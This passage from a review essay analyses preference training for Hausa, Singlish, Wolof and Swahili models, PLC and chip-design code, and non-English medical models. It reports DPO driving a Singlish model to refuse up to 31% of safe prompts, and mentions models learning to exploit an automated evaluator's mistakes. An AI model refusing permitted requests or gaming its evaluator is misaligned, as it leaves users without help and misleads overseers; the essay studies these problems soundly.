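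The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly old and small model, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. They fine-tuned one copy on the corrected examples and another on all 10,000, then applied DPO to each. The test used 500 harmful prompts and 200 ordinary ones written by native speakers. Google's Gemini judged every answer.

| Training | False refusals of ordinary prompts | Helpfulness on ordinary prompts | Language quality on harmful prompts |
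|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, corrected only | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| SFT, then DPO, corrected only | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT, all data | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| SFT, then DPO, all data | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

The quality score gives 1 point for good Hausa, half a point for middling Hausa and nothing for poor Hausa, then averages over all answers.

### A refusal rate of 100%

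All five versions, including the untrained one, had a perfect refusal rate on harmful prompts, but Gemini rated the Hausa in 96.2% of the untrained model's answers as poor. Many of these answers were probably not refusals. The judge marked an answer as safe if it either declined the request or was harmless, and the researchers counted every safe answer as a refusal. For example, the untrained model rambled about the shop when asked how to steal the candles.

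A model that can barely write Hausa cannot explain in Hausa how to make a weapon, so its refusal rate is almost no evidence of its values or future behaviour. It could become dangerous as its Hausa improves. Shen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by counting harmful answers only among relevant ones. A developer should also test the model on ordinary questions in the same language, to judge whether it could have answered the requests it refused.

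The false refusal rates have a similar problem. Gemini labelled each answer to an ordinary prompt as helpful, partial or refused, and the helpfulness score gives half a point for a partial answer. The untrained model scored 0.256, so at most 51% of its answers were labelled helpful or partial, and at least 49% were labelled refused. But the reported false refusal rate is 9.6%, which cannot come from the same labels as the helpfulness score. Perhaps it counts only answers that openly decline.

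The same applies to the models trained with DPO. Their false refusal rate was 11%, but judging by their helpfulness scores, about half of their answers were useless. When a user asked what *dahu* is (a Hausa food made from millet), both models replied in Chinese, which is not a refusal but does not show better judgement either.

### Why DPO did not protect the Hausa

Fine-tuning on all the data raised language quality from 0.02 to 0.35. Gemini rated 45% of that model's answers as good or middling. Together, these figures imply that only about a quarter were good. DPO then lowered language quality to 0.04.

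The way each loss changes the model's weights explains part of this. The direction of change, or gradient, is:

$$\nabla L_{\text{SFT}} = -\nabla\log\pi(y_c\mid x)$$

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\right]$$

Here m is the margin by which the model already favours the chosen answer, relative to its starting point. Fine-tuning moves the model towards everything in the chosen answer, including its grammar and vocabulary. DPO also moves the model away from the rejected answer, so the effects of whatever the two answers share cancel out. Both answers in a corrected pair are in edited Hausa, so the pair can teach the model to refuse but not to write well. DPO can also reduce its loss by making both answers less probable.

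This explains why DPO would not improve the Hausa, but the extent of the damage is harder to explain. After DPO, the model trained on corrected data scored within 1.5 points of the untrained model on every measure in the table, and its answer about the candles opens almost word for word like the untrained model's. Perhaps training on a few thousand examples had changed the model so little that DPO easily reversed the change. But the results would look much the same if the DPO run had accidentally started from the untrained model. The paper does not report the probability of the chosen answers before and after DPO, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

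Adding the uncorrected data to fine-tuning cut false refusals from 40.5% to 24.5% and raised language quality by 0.11. Fine-tuning uses only the chosen answer, and 7,000 more answers in Hausa, even clumsy ones, give the model more words and sentence patterns to learn from.

Adding the same data to DPO changed almost nothing. Lemofouet and colleagues say that the uncorrected pairs contained two safe answers of different quality instead of a safe one and an unsafe one. If the two answers are nearly alike, the terms in the bracket nearly cancel and the model learns little. It is odd that the uncorrected pairs differed from the corrected ones in this way, because both sets came from the same filtered pool. The translation program may have softened the answers, which the editors reversed only in the corrected set. If something went wrong in the DPO runs, no amount of data would have made a visible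 difference.

The corrected examples could have produced a second set of pairs, as in CAPO, with each edited refusal preferred to its raw translation. Both responses would be refusals, so they would differ in the quality of their Hausa. Such pairs might teach a model a distinction it hasn't already learned. In *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026), most models favoured a machine translation over a human alternative more than half the time, and even the best chose the human version only 58% of the time.

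### One judge for everything

No Hausa speaker checked Gemini's ratings, and some of them are hard to defend. The model fine-tuned on all the data defined *dahu* as an organisation that looks after animals, and Gemini rated the answer helpful and its Hausa good. It gave the same ratings to an answer with an invented name for the Emir of Kano. It also gave a top mark for language to a refusal that, read literally, tells a user who wants to steal a candle to "avoid something good".

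The improvement from fine-tuning is probably real, because even a weak judge can distinguish Hausa from Chinese or from a repeated string of keywords. But the score of 0.35 doesn't show how much of the new text a reader in Kano would call good Hausa.

### The opposite result in Singlish

Singlish is a creole spoken in Singapore that mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) turned real posts from Singaporean forums into prompts. For each unsafe prompt, GPT-4o wrote a refusal as the chosen answer, and SEA-Lion, the 8-billion-parameter model they were training, generated the rejected answer, so the preferences do not come from Singlish speakers.

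They compared DPO with KTO, which can also learn from single answers. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| SFT | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 |

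In Singlish, DPO made the model refuse far more safe prompts, whereas in Hausa the reported refusal rate for safe prompts fell. One would expect the Singlish result, because only the unsafe prompts had preference pairs and the refusal was preferred in every pair, so refusing always reduced the loss. KTO avoided the problem because it also learned from good answers to safe prompts. Without those answers, it did even worse than DPO. The safe prompts mattered more than the algorithm, and a developer could probably help DPO by adding pairs in which a useful answer is preferred to a needless refusal.

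The Hausa pairs also came from a safety dataset, so DPO should have pushed that model towards refusing too much. It apparently had the opposite effect, which is another reason to suspect that the model lost what it had learned in fine-tuning.

Refusals can also make toxicity results hard to interpret in Singlish. Lim and colleagues report a 99% reduction in toxicity, but their table shows a fall from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. After SFT and KTO, the model refused 99.6% of unsafe prompts, so nearly all of the answers still marked toxic must have been refusals. Some may have repeated an insult while declining to discuss it, or the automated classifier may have been wrong.

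### Wolof, with preferences from elsewhere

Preference training did not harm the target language in a much larger project for Wolof, which is spoken mostly in Senegal. In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models on 446,000 examples, mostly machine translations into Wolof or French-Wolof sentence pairs. They then applied DPO with 233,804 general preference pairs, nearly all in English and none in Wolof.

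Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score for understanding Wolof from 0.07 to 0.28 and its score for writing Wolof from −0.03 to 0.28, where 0 is the level of random answers. After DPO on preference pairs in other languages, the scores were 0.32 and 0.29, so fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the improvement and DPO lowered neither score. The Wolof project used at least 40 times as many fine-tuning examples as the Hausa project and updated all of the model's weights, which may have made the model less likely to lose the new language during DPO. The result shows that DPO does not always damage a language the model has learned, although the DPO loss does nothing to preserve it.

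Lecorvé and colleagues also checked Google Translate, one of their tools, by having two native speakers rate 50 of its sentences. The ratings averaged 4.59 out of 5 for meaning and 4.78 for language. The speakers gave identical scores about two-thirds of the time and rarely differed by more than a point. On the same sentences, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference translation barely correlated with the speakers' ratings of meaning (0.12), partly because Wolof has variable spelling and accepts many French words.

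Three Wolof speakers checked 450 of the automated judge's scores and accepted 95% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 99% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. This check is better than none, but it is easy to pass because someone who sees a score of 4 may accept it even if they would have given a 3 on their own. Independent scores from the speakers would have been more convincing.

The blind comparison is stronger evidence. Twelve Wolof speakers, all employees of the company that built the adapted models, compared answers from five systems on nine tasks. For quality of Wolof, the adapted 8-billion-parameter model had an estimated 59% chance of winning a comparison, against 60% for each of two Gemini models and 16% for the original Qwen. For overall preference, it was further behind the Gemini models, at 57% against their 64% and 67%.

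### Two readers of Swahili

In *Show Your Work in Swahili*, Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve school mathematics problems and explain the steps in Swahili. GPT-4.1 translated 7,473 problems from English, and an automatic quality filter kept about 2,300 of them. After fine-tuning the models, the researchers trained them further with GRPO, using a reward based on whether the answer was correct and how similar the explanation was to a translated reference. Answers in the wrong format received no reward.

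The best model solved 79.2% of the test problems, compared with 68.0% for GPT-4o under the same strict scoring. GPT-4o lost points under this scoring for stray symbols around correct answers. Two Swahili-speaking co-authors, one in Kenya and one in Tanzania, then compared the two models' explanations on 54 problems without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o overall, by an estimated 24.5 percentage points. When they preferred the trained model, the most common reason was its better Swahili.

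The two annotators gave the same verdict on only 41% of the pairs, largely because one called about half of them ties and the other never did. On the remaining pairs, they agreed more than four times in five. They seem to have shared a sense of which answer was better but differed over how big a difference had to be before it counted. A project that collects preferences from native speakers should settle how to treat small differences before it starts, for instance by asking for a strength of preference on every pair.

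### Native data or simply more data

In a review of safety research, Lemofouet and colleagues cite the shortage of native preference data as one cause of weak safety in low-resource languages. This is plausible, but none of the studies here separates the benefit of native data from the benefit of more data.

The Hausa experiment comes close to isolating the effect of corrections, but it lacked a model trained on 3,000 uncorrected examples. It compared 3,000 corrected examples with the same 3,000 plus 7,000 uncorrected ones, so the amount and the average quality of the data changed together. In Hindi, *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) compares translation methods and tests filtering. According to the review, 40,000 filtered examples did as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones or better, but all were translations. *Instructing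 Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that models trained on 1 million and 4 million instructions in a single language performed similarly, which suggests that adding more data stops helping at some point. *LuxInstruct* (2025) argues for using answers that people originally wrote in Luxembourgish rather than machine translations. Its dataset contains instructions and answers but no preferences.

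The closest evidence on native material comes from safety classifiers, which label text instead of writing it. The review describes CultureGuard, a classifier trained on culturally adapted data that native speakers had validated. In languages other than English, it outperformed classifiers trained on translated English data. But CultureGuard's training data was not native either, because language models had generated it.

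A direct test for Hausa could train copies of one model on the sets below, each changing one thing.

| Training set | What it tests |
|---|---|
| 3,000 uncorrected translated pairs | The starting point |
| 10,000 uncorrected translated pairs | More data |
| The first 3,000 pairs, corrected by speakers | Correction |
| The corrected pairs, with preferences given afresh by Hausa speakers | Whose preferences the model learns |
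| 3,000 prompts written by Hausa speakers, with answers edited and judged to the same standard | Native prompts |

Each set would need several training runs. Fine-tuning and DPO would need to be tested separately because the Hausa results suggest that they use data differently. Hausa speakers should compare the answers blind, on both translated prompts and new ones written in Hausa. If native data helps only on the new prompts, its main contribution is probably local subject matter rather than better language. The researchers would need about 780 comparisons, excluding ties, to detect a true win rate of 55% four times out of five, compared with the 54 in the Swahili study.

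They should also record how long each kind of pair takes. If a speaker can correct three translated pairs in the time it takes to write and judge one native pair, a community with a fixed budget needs to know whether 1,000 native pairs work better than 3,000 corrected ones.

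## Training on compiler, simulator and expert checks in engineering

In engineering, software can do part of a human rater's work at almost no cost. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of its language, and a simulator shows what a machine would do if the code controlled it. Developers can therefore label thousands of answers without human raters.

The remaining judgements are hard to obtain. Few people can judge the code for a particular plant, and *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (2025) describes the training data for specific vendors' equipment as scarce or confidential. Mistakes also vary widely in cost. If 9,999 good programs each save an engineer $100 worth of time and the next one destroys a $10 million production line, the savings come to about a tenth of the loss.

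### A compiler and a stand-in expert

In *Training LLMs for Generating IEC 61131-3 Structured Text with Online Feedback*, Haag, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write code for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run equipment such as conveyors and pumps. The model writes Structured Text, one of the standard PLC languages defined in IEC 61131-3, which resembles the older language Pascal.

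Public examples of Structured Text are rare, so the researchers, who work at Siemens, had GPT-4 convert Python solutions to programming problems. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model on 1,000 of the converted programs and 300 from a public library of controller functions. They then repeated these steps nine times:

1. The model writes 15 programs for each prompt.
2. A compiler checks them, and every program that fails becomes a rejected answer.
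3. GPT-3.5, standing in for an expert, judges whether each remaining program does what the prompt asked.
4. Every approved program is paired with every rejected one, and DPO trains the model on the pairs.

Compile failures can easily account for most of the pairs. If 6 of the 15 programs compile and GPT-3.5 approves 4 of them, pairing each approved program with the 11 others gives 44 pairs. In 36 of these, the rejected program does not compile. The other 8 compare an approved program with one that compiles but, according to GPT-3.5, does the wrong thing.

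If none of the 15 programs compiles, GPT-3.5 judges them all, so even the chosen one is invalid. At the untrained model's compile rate of 7%, this would happen for about a third of prompts, although the initial fine-tuning presumably raised that rate before the first round.

By the end, about 70% of the model's programs compiled, compared with 40% for GPT-3.5. In the final evaluation, GPT-4 rated about 45% of the programs correct in meaning. About 39% both compiled and were rated correct, so GPT-4 rated more than 40% of the programs that compiled as incorrect.

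The compile rate is solid evidence that compiler feedback, combined with some fine-tuning, can teach a model the syntax of a language it can barely write. The 39% is much less certain because nobody ran the programs, and Haag and colleagues recommend adding real software tests. The judge's instructions also told it to tolerate "minor mistakes", even though such code may control heavy machinery. Most of the prompts were converted programming problems, which seldom involve machine timing.

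### What compiling does not prove

A PLC works in repeated scans, reading its sensors, running its program and updating its outputs in each one. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran generated programs for 301 tasks alongside reference programs and compared the outputs after every scan. Across eight models and four ways of generating code, 84.0% of attempts compiled but only 72.1% behaved correctly.

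One task was a shift register, which holds four bits and moves each one place when a new bit arrives. GPT-4o's program stored the new bit before moving the old ones, so the new value spread to all four places. When a 0 arrived, 1111 became 0000 instead of 0111. Two scans later, a reset made the outputs match the reference again, so the program would have passed a test that checked only the final outputs.

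Chen and colleagues examined 157 programs that compiled but behaved wrongly. Checking only the last scan missed 98 of them, and checking every fifth scan missed 34. A developer who used either check as a reward would reinforce the faults it missed.

Even a test that checks every scan uses inputs fixed in advance, whereas a real machine's inputs depend on what the program does. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore connects each program to a simulated plant. In one example, the program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises a lift. If the gripper is slow, the lift rises without the workpiece. GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases but 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment.

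Kim and colleagues count safety violations separately from completed tasks. GPT-5.5 violated a safety constraint in 65% of its runs on hard motion-control tasks. GPT-4o had no violations on medium-difficulty material-handling tasks, but it completed only 1% of them. A program that never moved anything would also have no violations, so a low violation rate means little without the success rate.

Formal checks can also miss errors if the model writes both the code and the properties to check. In one case, the code and the properties both required a receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece before the gripper let go, but the receiver could confirm this only after the gripper let go. The program passed its checks but never released the workpiece.

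### Preference training after 2024

Little preference training on controller code seems to have followed the Siemens study. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) surveys related systems and names that study as the only example. In *MetaIndux-PLC*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned a model on a dataset built for industrial control.

Other projects apply the checks after training, when a model writes code. *SemaPLC* (2026) uses them to repair a program and decide whether to deliver it. Chen and colleagues had a model write tests and then five programs, and selected the program that did best on the tests. This raised the share of correct programs from 74.6% to 83.3%. This approach also works immediately with any new model, which may be one reason few groups have trained their own models.

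Preference training has been used more in chip design, where engineers describe circuits in languages such as Verilog and check them with testbenches, programs that feed inputs to a simulated circuit. In *Insights from Verification*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had each model write two versions of a circuit and preferred the one that passed more tests. DPO on about 1,800 such pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 49.8% to 52.4% on one benchmark and from 47.9% to 49.3% on another. The gains may be small partly because the tests were imperfect. GPT-4o wrote the tests and corrected them until the original circuit passed, so a fault in that circuit could carry over into the tests.

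When Wang and colleagues also included pairs whose rejected version did not compile, both scores fell slightly below their levels before DPO. This appears to conflict with the Siemens result, but the starting points were very different. The Qwen model's circuits already compiled about 92% of the time on the first benchmark, so it had little left to learn from compile failures. A developer should probably use such pairs early in training and drop them once most programs compile.

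Nadimi, Filom and colleagues (2025), in *TB or Not TB*, trained models to write testbenches. They built 182,870 pairs of testbenches and, in each pair, preferred the one with higher coverage, meaning that it exercised more of the circuit. They also multiplied DPO's β by the gap in coverage, scaled from 0 to 1, so at the start of training a pair with a scaled gap of 1 has ten times the weight of a pair with a gap of 0.1. They report up to 77% better code coverage than the untrained model when the best of 20 attempts is counted.

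A test can reach part of a circuit, and so count towards coverage, without being able to detect a wrong output there. Weighting pairs by their difference in coverage could also give too little weight to rare dangers. If two testbenches differ only because one reaches an emergency shutdown, their coverage is almost the same, so the pair barely affects training.

Reinforcement learning for chip design has also used other signals. *VERIRL* (2025) replaces testbench pass rates with a reward model that scores correctness, and *StepPRM-RTL* (Vijayaraghavan, Nitsure and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual steps. *FormalRTL* (2026) notes that even training on the results of a tool that checks whether two circuits are equivalent cannot guarantee that the next circuit will be correct.

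In hazard analysis and nuclear power, preference training seems to be rare or absent. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for parts of a hazard analysis that traces accidents to unsafe control actions. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a program lists every combination of controller, action and type of error, a language model fills in the details, and an engineer judges the result.

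One power-grid project uses expert corrections in training. In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration for Real-Time Optimal Power Flow* (2026), a language model turns operating requirements into feedback. Experts can revise this feedback before it is used to train a grid controller, which is not itself a language model.

### Rewards for each part of a program

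A preference pair rejects a whole program even if the compiler objected to one line. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, instead give every token its own reward:

$$r_t = \sum_k w_k\,c_k(t)$$

Here t is the token's position, c_k(t) is the token's score on measure k, and w_k is the weight of that measure. One measure covers syntax. Another comes from a linter, a program that scans code for likely faults and security problems. A third limits drift, and the rest are task-specific checks, such as a robot simulator. Where possible, the method traces a fault to the tokens responsible. A failed test of the whole program does not identify the faulty line, so the method spreads the penalty evenly over the code.

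The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs for robots and tested it on 80 tasks. Before training, 77 programs failed with Python errors and none solved its task. After training, 11 had Python errors, 28 violated the simulator's physical constraints, 27 ran without solving the task and 14 succeeded.

Most of the improvement was therefore in producing code that runs. A 7-billion-parameter model without this training solved 30 of the tasks, so a larger model was still the better choice. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues did not test giving the same rewards once per program, so the benefit of splitting them between tokens is unknown. They also did not test the method on industrial controllers.

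### One failure in 10,000

Suppose engineers prefer a new model's programs to the old model's on 60% of prompts. If the new model also writes a disastrous program for one prompt in 10,000, and the engineers reject it every time, the win rate falls to 0.6 × 0.9999, or 59.994%. The engineers would need to make about 270 million comparisons for a drop that small to exceed twice the standard error.

The same difficulty arises in training. A random set of 10,000 pairs has a 37% chance of containing no example of the failure. If it does contain one, ordinary DPO gives that pair no extra weight for the consequences of the failure, so it could count for no more than a pair in which an engineer preferred clearer variable names.

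### A separate cost model and a final test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, separate safety from helpfulness. People label which response in each pair is more helpful and which is more harmful. A reward model learns from the helpfulness labels and a cost model from the harm labels. Reinforcement learning then raises the reward while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a threshold τ.

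The trained model must also pass a test on prompts kept out of training. The cost model scores its answers, and the program calculates an upper bound on the average:

$$U = \bar g + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

Here ḡ is the average cost minus τ, s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of answers and t is a value from Student's t-distribution. The developer chooses δ, the accepted risk of releasing a model whose true average cost is above τ. The program returns the model only if U is zero or below. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the developer can keep the old model.

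Suppose ḡ is −0.1, s is 2 and δ is 10%. The model passes with 4,000 answers, where U is about −0.06, but fails with 100, where U is about +0.16, because the sample is too small.

The guarantee limits how often the procedure releases a bad model. It does not mean that a released model has a 90% chance of being safe. If a developer tested 100 models that were all slightly over the threshold, an average of up to 10 would pass, and every model that passed would be bad.

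In 30 trials with δ set to 10%, the procedure never returned a model over the threshold. That would happen only 4% of the time if the true failure rate were 10%, so the result supports the method. But those trials used a learned cost model to define "unsafe".

The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, even if those scores are wrong. A cost model trained on general complaints about harm might assign a low cost to a pump program with a reversed comparison. Testing more answers would make the estimate of that cost more precise but would not correct the model's error.

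Even the threshold, τ, is uncertain. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so its costs, like rewards, have no absolute meaning. Adding 5 to all of them would leave the loss unchanged but could turn a pass into a fail. Chittepu and colleagues leave out the extra loss terms that an earlier method, Safe RLHF, used to push the costs of harmful and harmless answers apart. Someone therefore has to set τ by comparing the costs of answers with experts' labels of them as safe or unsafe.

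Even with a perfect cost model, the test can miss rare failures because it measures average cost. If one answer in 10,000 has a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is about −0.99, well below a threshold of zero. A test of 4,000 answers would also have a 67% chance of containing no failures.

An engineer could instead score each failure as 1 and everything else as 0, but the t-test is unsuitable for these scores. If 4,000 answers contain no failures, the average and standard deviation are both zero, so the formula gives an upper bound of zero on the failure rate. An exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,700, with 90% confidence. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the engineer would need about 23,000 answers in a row without a failure.

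One expert would take about two years to review that many programs at ten minutes each. A simulator could check them much faster but might miss some failures. If it detected only 80% of them, the engineer would need about 29,000 runs with no detected failures to have the same confidence.

Failures are too rare in ordinary output to measure that detection rate, so testers have to introduce some on purpose. Kim and colleagues wrote 542 deliberately faulty programs to test their simulator's rules, and every one triggered the rule it was meant to break. Test conditions also have to match those in the plant, since Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that prompts in use resemble those in the test. If the gripper never closes slowly in the simulator, 23,000 runs without a failure are no evidence about what happens when it closes slowly in the plant.

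## Medical feedback outside English

Medical advice also depends on local conditions that an evaluation can leave out, such as whether the nearest clinic in Kano has malaria tests. No simulator can check such advice, so a rater needs to know medicine, the language and the local conditions.

### The size of the gap

*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much medical ability models lose outside English. Its dataset, GlobMed, has more than 800,000 entries in 20 languages. Seven of these are low-resource, though Hausa is not among them. Language models translated 11 existing medical datasets, and medical experts rated samples of the translations. The researchers then tested 56 models in 12 of the languages.

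In MedNLI, one of their tests, a model reads a sentence from a clinical note and must decide whether it supports a second statement, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would score about 33%. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.4 | 80.4 | 65.7 | 54.1 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.3 | 17.8 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 18.5 |
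| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on GlobMed | 90.0 | 76.9 | 64.6 | 65.0 | 64.2 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so these scores may understate what current models can do. It lost only 6 points in Swahili but 43 in Wolof, which suggests that an average over low-resource languages is a poor estimate of performance in any one of them.

Qwen3-4B scored well below chance in the African languages, so it was probably failing to give a usable answer. Fine-tuning on example answers raised its scores above GPT-5's in Yoruba and Wolof. Some of this gain must come from learning the answer format, and the training questions came from the same collections as the test questions. On HeadQA, a Spanish exam for health workers, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 14.2% to 41.7% in Wolof but lowered it from 76.5% to 71.7% in English and from 69.7% to 56.4% in Spanish.

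*CLINIC*, a benchmark by Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), has 28,800 samples in 15 languages, including Hausa. They tested 13 models on 18 tasks, one of which instructs the model to express uncertainty rather than guess. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 90.7% on this task in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, but 24.5% in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. DeepSeek-R1's score fell only from 90.7% to 84.0%. A model that always expressed uncertainty would score perfectly, so a high score is not necessarily good. But Phi-4-mini's drop is worrying, because a model should express more uncertainty in a language it handles less well.

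CLINIC takes its reference material mainly from MedlinePlus, an American government website with professionally translated pages, and GlobMed keeps the original answers when it translates questions. Both can therefore measure how far a model falls short of a fixed standard in another language, but not whether that standard suits patients in, for example, Kano, Nigeria.

### Separating language from medicine

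A model may give a wrong medical answer in Yoruba because it misinterpreted the question, lacked the medical information, or expressed correct information badly. A Yoruba speaker without medical training could correct only the bad expression.

*Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) compares five models' answers to the same patient cases in French and English. Physicians wrote 180 short cases in French and translated them into English. Two physicians then scored the answers on an 18-point scale, with separate scores for reasoning (13 points), diagnosis (3) and expression (2).

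Four models scored 0.37 to 0.91 points higher in English than in French, while OpenAI's o3 showed no overall difference. Llama 3.1 405B had the largest gap, but expression accounted for only 0.06 of its 0.91 points and the final diagnosis for 0.11. The rest came from weaker reasoning in French, such as failing to consider other diagnoses, so French speakers who only polished the wording would have missed most of the problem.

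However, the two physicians agreed much less when scoring these qualities than when scoring the final diagnosis. Their average kappa was 0.15 for expression and 0.12 for alternative diagnoses, compared with 0.61 for the final diagnosis. French also has much more text online than Hausa, so poor expression could account for much more of the gap in Hausa.

Translation errors can change the medical meaning of a text. For *HiMed*, a project on medical reasoning in Hindi, Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o translate 50 medical sentences, and experts found that 19 of the translations distorted the meaning. In one, an African-American teenager became a teenager with an African trypanosomal infection, the family of diseases that includes sleeping sickness. A doctor judging answers to the Hindi version might well prefer one that recommends treatment for the wrong disease.

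### Exam answers as feedback

Exams are a cheap alternative to asking clinicians for preferences, because an answer key already contains the profession's judgement. Kawakami, Suzuki and Iwasawa (2025), in *Stabilizing Reasoning in Medical LLMs with Continued Pretraining and Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used the Japanese medical licensing exam this way. They first trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on Japanese medical text, then had it answer exam questions from 2017 and earlier with explanations. For each question, they ranked three kinds of response:

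1. the correct answer with a verified explanation
2. a response by the model that reached the correct answer
3. a response by the model that reached a wrong answer

The researchers used the answer key to sort the model's own attempts, and they assumed that the verified explanation was better than anything the model wrote. They did not have a doctor compare the responses.

They trained on the resulting pairs with reasoning preference optimization (RPO), which adds a term to the DPO loss:

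$$L_{\text{RPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\log\pi(y_c\mid x)$$

The added term rises whenever the chosen answer becomes less probable, so it counteracts likelihood displacement. Kawakami and colleagues set its weight, α, to 10. The table shows scores on the exams from 2018 to 2022, as percentages of the available points.

| Training | Answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 71.0 |
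| Medical text | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Medical text, then DPO | 86.8 | 84.8 |
| Medical text, then RPO | 86.8 | 86.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training on medical text. Preference training with RPO barely changed the score for answers alone, but it kept the score from dropping when the model also had to explain its answers. GPT-4o still scored slightly higher with explanations, at 88.1%.

The test uses a Japanese standard, which is an advantage over a translated American exam. But the score counts only the final choice, so readers cannot use it to tell a medical error from a misread question, or to judge whether the explanations became sounder or better written.

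HiMed-8B, the Hindi model, also learned from answer keys. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on translated Western medical questions and on material from Hindi books about Indian systems of medicine. They then used GRPO with two rewards. One gives 1 for a correct answer with reasoning, 0.1 for a wrong answer with reasoning and 0 for an answer without reasoning. The other is the share of the response's tokens that are Hindi. Training maximises:

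$$J = (1-\lambda)\,J_{\text{accuracy}} + \lambda\,J_{\text{Hindi}} - \beta\times\text{drift}$$

The weight λ starts high and falls during training, so training at first favours a response that reasons wrongly in Hindi over one that reasons correctly in English, and later reverses that preference.

The correctness labels came from a small model trained as a verifier, not from a clinician. Its labels matched those of two medical experts on 96.7% of 300 ordinary responses. Its accuracy was 82.3% on 300 harder cases in which GPT-5 had reversed the logic or changed a number, an obvious danger in advice about doses.

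HiMed-8B averaged 49.2% accuracy in Hindi, compared with 34.2% for the original Llama model, and the gap between English and Hindi accuracy shrank from 16.6 to 7.1 points. When the model was trained without the Hindi reward, its Hindi accuracy was 46.7%. Two medical experts preferred the version trained with that reward in 67.4% of blind comparisons, excluding ties.

Counting Hindi tokens is a crude way to reward good Hindi, since the sentence about the trypanosomal teenager would earn nearly full marks. Jiang and colleagues therefore had two medical experts who read Hindi well rate answers to 500 open-ended questions, scoring language and medicine separately. Ratings for natural Hindi rose from 2.96 to 3.84 out of 5, while accuracy rose from 0.19 to 0.30. If accuracy is the share of correct answers, as it appears to be, about 70% of the answers were still wrong. A rater who knew Hindi but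 not medicine could easily have approved many of them.

### An evaluator trained on Chinese ethics

Some local standards concern ethics rather than medical fact, such as when a doctor may tell relatives about a patient's diagnosis. In *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics*, Jin, Ying and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, MedES, from 260 Chinese medical, ethical and legal sources. They also trained an automated evaluator on experts' labels. It wrote targeted prompts and gave structured feedback on ethics, which they used to align a 7-billion-parameter model through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization.

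The experts' judgement therefore reached the model through the evaluator. Jin and colleagues report that the evaluator was over 97% accurate within its domain, and that the aligned model beat much larger ones on core ethical tasks. This accuracy is encouraging, but a model in training can learn to exploit an evaluator's rare mistakes, as the rubric experiments showed. The feedback concerns ethics rather than language, and the standard is explicitly Chinese.

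Jin and colleagues suggest that other countries could replace the Chinese sources with their own. An evaluator trained on Chinese experts' labels would also need new labels, because written rules seldom specify how to weigh a patient's wishes against a family's. The labels would probably be harder to replace than the sources.

### Nigerian doctors and two Nigerian models

Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) tested models made for Nigeria at HelpMum, an organisation that runs health chatbots on WhatsApp. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health and another on more than 9,000 about vaccination. They trained the models only on example answers and mention learning from human feedback as future work. They do not name the language, but they leave Nigerian Pidgin and local languages to later studies, so the models probably worked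 in English. The study therefore tests local medical content rather than medicine in a low-resource language.

Two Nigerian physicians rated answers to 100 questions on each topic without knowing which model had written them. The table compares the original model with the fine-tuned ones.

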